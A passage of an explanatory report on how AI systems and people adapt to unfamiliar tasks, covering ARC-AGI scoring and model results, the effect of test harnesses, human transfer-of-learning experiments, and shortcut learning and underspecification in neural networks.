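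The method needs samples from the changed game, so researchers can't use it to anticipate a change that nobody has thought of. It also needs an earlier version of the task for comparison, which doesn't exist when the player has never seen the game before. Researchers then need something else to compare with, and the ARC-AGI tests compare AI systems with people.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by moving every object to the bottom. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024. Reasoning models then made rapid progress.

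ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules combine several steps. A typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, and a more expensive system built on Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%.

Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation's technical report, explains how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use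 those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data evidently included ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

Heavy practice can produce a high score without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with just 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing together took about four hours on a single graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

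### A game without instructions

These puzzles fall just short of level three because their examples show the solver what a correct answer looks like. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) introduced a set of games that don't even give examples. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. AI models receive each screen as text, along with the number of the current level. Their prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but doesn't explain what winning involves.

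One of the public games, cd82, shows what a player has to do. The screen includes a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. The player first explores by trying the controls, and can discover that one key rotates the container and another pours paint. It then has to form a model of the game, here that the container's position determines where the paint lands, and infer that the goal is to reproduce the picture. Finally, it has to plan a series of rotations and pours that does so, and revise the plan if the paint lands in the wrong place.

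The designers tried to make the games playable with very little prior knowledge. They assume that players understand that objects persist and can collide, and that they recognise symmetry, gravity and things that act with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player choosing moves at random may complete it, while later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

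To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the length of a single program that could play both games with the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical version of the program-length measure in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### How ARC Prize scores a level

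The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed with the number the AI system needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person completes a level in 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system scores (10 / 20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, slow trial and error earns almost no credit. Official runs also stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that needed 100 would be stopped at 50 and score zero. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

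A level's number is also its weight in the average for the game. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. Suppose a system completes the first three levels with scores of 100%, 25% and 1% and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 1%) / 21, or about 7.3%.

At first, ARC Prize took its human baseline from the second-best player on each level and capped every level score at 100%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it changed both rules in April 2026. One player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching, and a system that easily beat people on every level but one could not reach 100%. The baseline now comes from the median player, and a level can count for up to 115%, so a strong result on one level can make up for a weaker result on another. The score for a whole game still can't exceed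 100%. (The technical report's text gives the 115% limit, but its formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level.) According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### What the human baseline represents

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had 90 minutes, saw each game only once, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It tested 414 candidate games this way, and the final test has 135.

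ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games because it included a game only if people could solve it. The typical tester did much less well. The foundation's counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games from 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

The human figure for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. Few individuals could therefore score 100%, because they would have to match a different set of successful players on each level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average there is probably lower.

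### Why the models of spring 2026 scored under 1%

The table shows models' scores on the same set of private games. The two harnesses (the software through which a model plays) differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.2 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5 |
| By May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18 |
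| By May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43 |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

On 1 May, ARC Prize published a study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often found out what individual actions did but failed to combine these facts. In the task cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates the container by move four and the key that pours paint by move six, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring to copy the picture.

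Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, because the top of the screen had something like a row of bricks. It then wasted its moves following Breakout's rules. In Gentner's terms, this was a bad analogy because it matched how the objects looked and ignored how they were related.

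Completing a level could also mislead a model. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The game is about pushing shapes to where they fit, but the first level was simple enough that acting on the wrong theory happened to work. Opus 4.7 treated its success as confirmation and got stuck on the second level. It could have avoided this by trying a move that would have different results under the two theories.

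Opus 4.7 tended to choose a theory early and keep it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but failed to act on it. In one game, it identified that two objects moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations.

### How the harness affects the score

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

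OpenAI changed two settings that it also uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible. A model with frozen weights can adapt to a game only through what is in its input. If a harness deletes the model's conclusions after each move, it removes much of the adaptation that the test is meant to measure. A harness that keeps them therefore better measures whether a system can adapt. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers because it treats them all alike.

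A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a particular game. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. It also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

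*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as proof that such harnesses help with familiar games and not with unfamiliar ones. The example is less clear, because tr87 is not among the three games the report names as the researchers' targets. Difficulty could also explain part of the contrast, since half the people who tried tr87 finished it but only one in seven finished bp35. The 97.1% does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send valid moves, so the test's format can't explain its score of zero.

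### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives scores for both harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI did in its own experiment. The table shows how the score and the cost of a full run varied with the amount of reasoning the model was set to do.

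| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions to finish each game. Reasoning effort affected the score greatly with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That run would have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the score presumably came from keeping a usable history of the game.

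ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own notation for tracking the state of play. Opus 4.7 had failed at this step when it identified what each key did but not how the actions fitted together. R&D World reports that, in the run at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

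News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. Astra still did far better when the harnesses were the same or similar. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Only a rough comparison is available for the adapter, with which Astra scored 99.9%. A comment in an online discussion, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's launch material as estimating that GPT-5.6 Sol would score around 30% with a similar harness.

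Astra's score of 62.7% may also be more impressive than it looks. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is about right, Astra probably did better than most people on the private games, even though it lost its reasoning after every move. Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% may also understate its ability. The Next Web reports that it completed every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. But the more knowledge of the games Nvidia's engineers put into the harness, the less this result shows about what the model could already do.

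People still learn the games much more cheaply. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game across the 55 games. Testers tried about nine games in a session, so ARC Prize paid them less than $20 per game, including the bonus for finishing it.

### Better adaptation, or more practice?

A rise from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months could mean that the newest models adapt to unfamiliar situations, or that their training came to include many similar games.

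The way Astra won supports the first explanation. It used too few moves to have succeeded by trying everything. In a 2025 preview contest, the winner was a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and then explored widely, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. The Provider Adapter can't have supplied the solutions, since The Next Web describes it as a set of documented features that any developer can use, and these contain no advice about games. The designers also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize notes that one entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

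The history of the earlier tests supports the second explanation. Developers have been able to see the games' screen format, controls and general style since March, and for a few games since the preview. A game that automatically signals when a level is complete suits reinforcement learning, because no person has to judge the result. A developer could have a model write thousands of similar games and practise on them. The model would then be familiar with this kind of game, though not with the individual private games, and would have learned to press every key once, watch what changes, and look for a target picture on the screen.

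Practice would also explain why Astra needed only half as many moves as people did, since the testers had never seen a game in this format. It could also explain the 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, because a practised player has less to work out. But this is only a possibility, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it or rule it out unless the company discloses what Astra trained on.

Keeping games private prevents only some kinds of preparation. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. Because the last two groups are secret, developers can't write rules for those particular games or train on published solutions to them. Commercial models are scored on the semi-private games, which must be sent to the developer's computers if the model runs there. ARC Prize considers the resulting risk of a leak small and reserves the fully private games for its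 competition.

Keeping the test games secret cannot stop developers from training their systems on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and commits the foundation to discounting scores that result from it as far as possible, but the foundation has no access to the developers' training data. It can make the private games less like the public ones, so that training on games like the public ones helps less, but training on a much wider range of games could still include some that resemble the private ones.

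Both explanations can be partly true. By the definition in the first section, Astra adapted, because it had to discover each private game's rules while playing, and its behaviour changed as a result. We don't know how unfamiliar the games were to it. If it had practised on thousands of similar ones, they were closer to level one than to level three. To find out, researchers could compare two versions of a model, one trained on games and one not, or use a test whose format developers had never seen.

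Even if the games were entirely new to Astra, they are an easy form of level three. ARC Prize points out that they are bounded and deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The player can also tell that it has succeeded when a new level starts. An ambulance program connected to an unexplained operation might have to wait hours to see what a control did, get a different result the next day, and never get any sign that it had done well. Partly for these reasons, ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

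### Hard problems with familiar rules

A new problem can also be of a familiar kind. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but the model scored 7.8% on the private games through the Standard harness.

Someone working on an open problem in mathematics knows exactly what they must prove or disprove, and the rules of proof are the same as in any other problem. A model's training text also contains a huge amount of mathematics. The hard part is finding an argument that specialists have missed. In the games, the player has to discover what the problem is. The solution is usually short after that, and at least two of the about ten people who tried each game found it.

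GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the games partly because the harness deleted its reasoning. But even when its reasoning was kept, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, below OpenAI's estimate for an average member of the public.

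## Do people adapt better than machines?

ARC Prize and many other researchers who test adaptation judge AI systems by comparing them with people. Psychologists have studied how well people carry their skills to new settings for more than a century, and much of what they have found suggests that people do this less easily than such comparisons can make it seem.

### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up.

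In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students read a story before they tried the puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off and small groups can pass safely. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road to arrive at the same time.

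| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| Fortress in the middle of a country | Tumour inside a body |
| Whole army | Strong ray |
| Small groups of soldiers | Weak rays |
| Many roads to the fortress | Not mentioned |
| Groups arrive together | Rays meet at the tumour |

The match is incomplete. The puzzle doesn't mention that many paths lead to the tumour, so the solver has to supply that. The army and the ray also play different roles, since the mines would destroy the army, whereas the ray itself destroys tissue.

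The next table gives the percentage of people in three of the experiments who thought of the converging rays. The hint was to try using a story they had read, with no explanation of how it matched the puzzle.

| Experiment | No story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story available while solving | 8 | – | 76 |
| Story memorised along with two others | – | 20 | 92 |
| Story memorised alone | 10 | 43 | 76 |

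The group that scored 20% had only 15 people, and the one that scored 92% had 12. Pedone et al. (2001) give rounder figures for the 1980 experiments and a second series from 1983. About 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, 30% solved it with the story, and another 50% solved it after the hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

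People did much worse without the hint because they didn't think of applying the fortress story, not because they had forgotten it. Those who had memorised three stories recalled about 33 of its 43 statements whether or not they later got the hint. The high scores with the hint show that most people could apply the story, but 12 of the 15 people without a hint said that using the stories had not occurred to them. Novick and Holyoak (1991) therefore treat retrieving an earlier problem as a separate process from mapping it onto the new one.

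Having the puzzle in mind didn't help people notice the connection. Gick and Holyoak had 20 people work on the puzzle for ten minutes, memorise the fortress story, and then go back to the puzzle. Only 35% then solved it without a hint.

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people notice the analogy between a story and a puzzle. According to Needham and Begg (1991), stating the story's principle or drawing a diagram of it rarely worked, but reading two analogous stories did. In a later study by Spencer and Weisberg, even two stories failed when a new experimenter presented the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) got better results with three stories than with one, but only when people made specific comparisons between them.

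A letter-string puzzle shows the worked example beside the question, so it tests whether a solver can use an analogy, not whether the solver would have thought of it. When people did better than the language models on unfamiliar symbols, they were therefore better at using an analogy they had been given. The general-purpose models that were given examples of forces were much like the students without a hint. They didn't apply Newton's law, although it must have appeared many times in their training data. A fair comparison would give people and models the same hint, or give it to neither.

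### What makes one setting far from another

The fortress and the tumour belong to very different subjects, but the students read about both on paper in the same hour. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) separates nine dimensions of transfer so that researchers can state such differences explicitly. Six of them concern the context, and the table illustrates these six with an ambulance dispatcher who has finished a training course.

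| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Ambulances in another city | Crews repairing power lines |
| Physical context | The training room | A control room across town |
| Time | The next day | Five years later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | Real emergencies |
| Social context | Alone, as in training | In a team |
| Modality | Typed reports, as in training | Radio |

The other three dimensions concern what the person carries over. The first is whether the skill is a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is whether researchers look for an improvement in speed, accuracy or choice of approach. The third is whether the person only has to carry out the skill, or must first recall it and recognise that it applies. Gick and Holyoak's hint changed only the third. Spencer and Weisberg changed the context slightly, with a new experimenter and typeface, and that was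 enough to remove the benefit of the two stories.

Barnett and Ceci concluded that a century of research had produced substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody had tested other important conditions. They called it "misguided" to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

### Does chess, music or memory training make people better at other things?

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess or music, or practised working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests. Chess may improve their thinking, or clever people may be more likely to take it up. Experiments can separate the two explanations by comparing children who get the training with children who don't.

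The table shows gains in standard deviations. An average child who gained 0.34 would score higher than about 63% of the children without training. A passive control group does nothing extra, while an active one does another engaging activity, which accounts for the effects of novelty and of expecting to improve.

| Training and what researchers tested | All studies | Passive control | Active control |
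|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, on other abilities | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music, on other abilities | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory, on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory, on other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Far transfer almost vanishes when studies use active control groups, but near transfer remains. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports a larger analysis that also covers adults and video games, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The average effect for far transfer was 0.12, but it fell to 0.00 with only active control groups and a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

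Gobet and Sala also address the objection that averaging hides differences between kinds of training. A group of 48 researchers had argued in 2019 that each kind should have its own pattern of effects. Gobet and Sala tested whether the averages for different kinds of training varied more than chance would produce, and found that they did not. This is good evidence for memory training in adults, which had 27 samples, but weak evidence for chess, which had three, too few to be likely to reveal a difference.

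Other reviews report more mixed results. *Training Willpower* counts four meta-analyses out of 16 that found significant far transfer, and notes that they combine several kinds of transfer, from laboratory tasks to schoolwork. *An investigation of far and near transfer in a gamified visual learning paradigm* cites a meta-analysis that found promising effects on attention and spatial ability, but suggests that Sala and Gobet may have reached a different conclusion because their methods were stricter. It also notes that most studies had only 13 to 45 participants, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Pooling the studies reduces this problem, so a large general benefit now looks very unlikely, though particular kinds of training may still have small benefits.

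The pattern fits an old theory by Thorndike and Woodworth that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the tasks share elements. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits for over a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. He improved by learning to group digits using things he already knew, not by strengthening his memory in general.

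Measured this way, people don't appear to transfer skills any better than the language models in the training experiments. Compared with active control groups, memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 and other abilities by 0.05, a transfer ratio of about 0.11. The agent trained on office work gained about a third as much on software changes as on new office tasks. But the two ratios use different units, and children start a memory course with general abilities they have already exercised in everyday life, so the course may add little. These experiments also test whether one activity improves the mind in general, not how fast a chess player would learn a new board game.

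### Few examples, lasting lessons and self-checks

The case for a human advantage rests mostly on how few examples people need. Adults solved letter-string puzzles in invented symbols after seeing one example, and ARC Prize's testers worked out unfamiliar games within a session. The difference is largest in language. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on little text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 100,000 times as much. The model learned many languages and far more facts than any child knows, so the results aren't equivalent, but children need far fewer words to become fluent.

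People also keep learning. A dispatcher who finds out on Monday that a bridge is closed still knows it on Thursday, without retraining. A model with frozen weights retains such a fact only while it stays in the input. However, GPT-6 Astra's results with the two harnesses suggest that good record-keeping can partly substitute for lasting memory, at least over the length of a game.

The evidence is weakest for the third supposed advantage, that people check their own understanding. Some AI systems do this badly. Claude Opus 4.7 took one lucky win as proof of a wrong theory, and Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know about events that happened long after its knowledge ended. But GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge at the right point, and people make similar mistakes. In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups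 one after another down a single road, ten then suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading it out can't work, because the healthy tissue and the tumour would still be affected equally. The students may have known that, since the instructions told them to write down every idea, even one they later rejected.

### How much practice StarCraft II takes

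Sceptics about AI progress often support the claim that people learn faster with the example of AlphaStar. This system from the company DeepMind reached Grandmaster level, the top league, in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The argument puts its practice at 60,000 years of games against versions of itself. It then deliberately overestimates human practice, supposing that a professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35:

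35 × 16/24 ≈ 23.3 years of play

60,000 / 23.3 ≈ 2,600

A professional would therefore have learned about 2,600 times faster. With a more realistic 10,000 hours of practice, or 1.14 years of continuous play, the ratio would be about 53,000. Both figures leave out the human games that AlphaStar learned to imitate before it started playing against itself, so they understate its experience.

But the figure for AlphaStar depends on what one counts. DeepMind said that each agent in an earlier version, which beat two professionals under easier conditions, had experienced up to 200 years of play. Dividing that by 23.3 gives less than nine. That isn't clearly the right figure either, because the agents learned by playing against one another, so each benefited from the others' practice.

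People also bring earlier experience to the game. A beginner already knows what a map, an enemy and a retreat are, and can read a guide. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters by disguising the objects in a simple video game while keeping its structure. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Earlier experience can't account for the ratio of 2,600, though, because the calculation already counts every waking hour of a person's life, at 16 hours a day for 35 years.

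This comparison leaves out evolution. If 500 million years of animal evolution counted as practice, AlphaStar would instead have learned about 8,000 times faster than people. But evolution included no practice at StarCraft, and it can pass on only what fits in a genome, which for people is under a gigabyte. In Chollet's terms, people inherit priors. AlphaStar had priors too, in the design of its network and in an interface that listed the units on the map, and nobody knows how to measure the two sets of priors on the same scale.

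The result also depends on whether one measures experience or time. DeepMind trained the Grandmaster version of AlphaStar in 44 days by running a great many games at once, while a person needs years to become a professional. A system like AlphaStar might master a new game before people do if the game were easy to simulate, but people would have the advantage where experience is scarce, as with floods or rare diseases.

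AlphaStar is also an old system that could play only one game. Astra won most levels of ARC Prize's private games in fewer moves than the median person. Its lead disappears if we count the text and practice used to train it. People are therefore ahead in learning over a lifetime, but the best models can now match or beat them at adapting within a short, well-defined task.

### Is human intelligence general?

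If people transfer skills so unevenly, they may be a poor model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general because people can't see their own blind spots. Their co-author Yann LeCun is a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Evolution, they say, made people good at what survival required, such as moving and understanding physical space. They give chess as an example of something that survival didn't require and that people do badly. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards.

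Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. It would not have to do everything at once, and they expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so they argue against using the same AI for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. They base this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

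Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already rejected the claim about people in December 2025, and that Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis says the critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. He considers brains general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

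Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They are right that the share is tiny. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nearly all of these assignments have no pattern and nobody would want to learn them, so their number is little evidence of how well people cope with problems that matter.

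Much of this dispute is about words. Hassabis describes what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can do with limited ones, so both could be true. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling such an intelligence general and to his using people as the benchmark. The chess example doesn't resolve the dispute, because it concerns how well a person can eventually do one thing, while generality usually means how many things a person can learn.

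Researchers could test the claim that specialists outperform generalists by giving one of each the same data and computing power and comparing them on the specialist's task. However, Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a generalist might keep up if it has specialised parts, and they count that as specialisation. Unless they say in advance what would count as a generalist, almost any result would fit their view.

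Speed of adaptation can be measured in principle, but their proposal doesn't specify whether to count examples, hours or energy, and the result depends heavily on that choice, as AlphaStar shows. It also doesn't specify which tasks are useful enough to count. Unlike Chollet's formula, their measure doesn't account for a system's prior knowledge, so a system that had practised similar tasks would appear to adapt quickly.

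If evolution and everyday life have specialised human learning, people should slow down sharply when a task stops resembling the physical world, even if its structure stays the same. Dubey and colleagues' disguised game supports this prediction, since it took people about ten times as long as the original. Many still finished it, which is consistent with people being able to learn well beyond their speciality, only slowly. Testing an AI system on both versions, without prior exposure to either, would show whether the disguise slows it down as much.

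## Why do learned skills fail outside their training domain?

Disguising the objects in a video game slows people down because it removes cues they have relied on all their lives. AI models also rely on cues they learned in training, and some of those cues don't help in other domains. Researchers have proposed this as one of several causes of failure outside the training domain. The causes overlap, and a single failure can have more than one.

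### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel", scores 95% on these photographs and about 95% on test photographs from the same collection. On photographs of cows on a beach, it scores 0% because it labels every cow a camel.

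A classifier that used the animal's shape would work on the beach, but training gives it only a slight advantage over one that uses the background. Both rules give the same answer for 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Only the other 50 distinguish between them, and a large network may simply memorise those.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this failure with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. The moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked too. No test with the same arrangement could show whether the network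 was using shape, position or the number of white pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared in the scans, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Newer models make similar mistakes. The robot models of 2025 that repeated a grasping movement after the target had gone were relying on the rest of the scene, and GPT-5.5 mistook a game for Breakout because it had a row of bricks.

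More data of the same kind may not help. In a million photographs with the same proportions, the background would still predict the animal correctly 95% of the time, although the 50,000 exceptions would be harder to memorise. Changing the proportions helps more. If half of each animal's photographs showed grass and half showed sand, the background would be useless for telling the animals apart, and the classifier would have to rely on the animal's own features.

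The shortcut a model learns depends on its architecture as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image, could not have learned to use the positions of the stars and moons. The theory explains failures better than it predicts them, because people usually identify a shortcut only after it has caused trouble.

### Underspecification

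D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that copies of a model trained on the same data can behave quite differently in new conditions. A shortcut in the data can't fully explain this, because it should make all the copies fail in the same way. The researchers call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data, so that which one engineers get is partly chance.

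One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease, and N the whole population. The rate of change in infections is

dI/dt = β (S/N) I − I/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference, but not β or D separately.

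In an invented example, β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, so the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, the growth rate is 0.7 − 0.5, also 0.2 per day. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%. More weeks of early data would hardly help a hospital choose between them, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would show which one is right.

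D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The table shows their average accuracy and how much it varied between copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
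|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 | 0.2 |

A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied similarly when tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

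However, pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the copies differed by only a few points. Underspecification explains why some copies did better than others, but not why all 50 did badly. Training might still produce a copy that handles pixelated images well, since changing the seed explores only a few of the possible models.

Underspecification also needs a different remedy from the problem of a misleading feature that improves accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have lowered the classifier's score. In an underspecified problem, a sound model scores as well as an unsound one, so engineers can add a requirement, such as stable accuracy across cameras, without reducing accuracy on ordinary test data. This evidence is from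 2020, and repeating the experiment on a frontier model would mean training it dozens of times.

### Thin coverage

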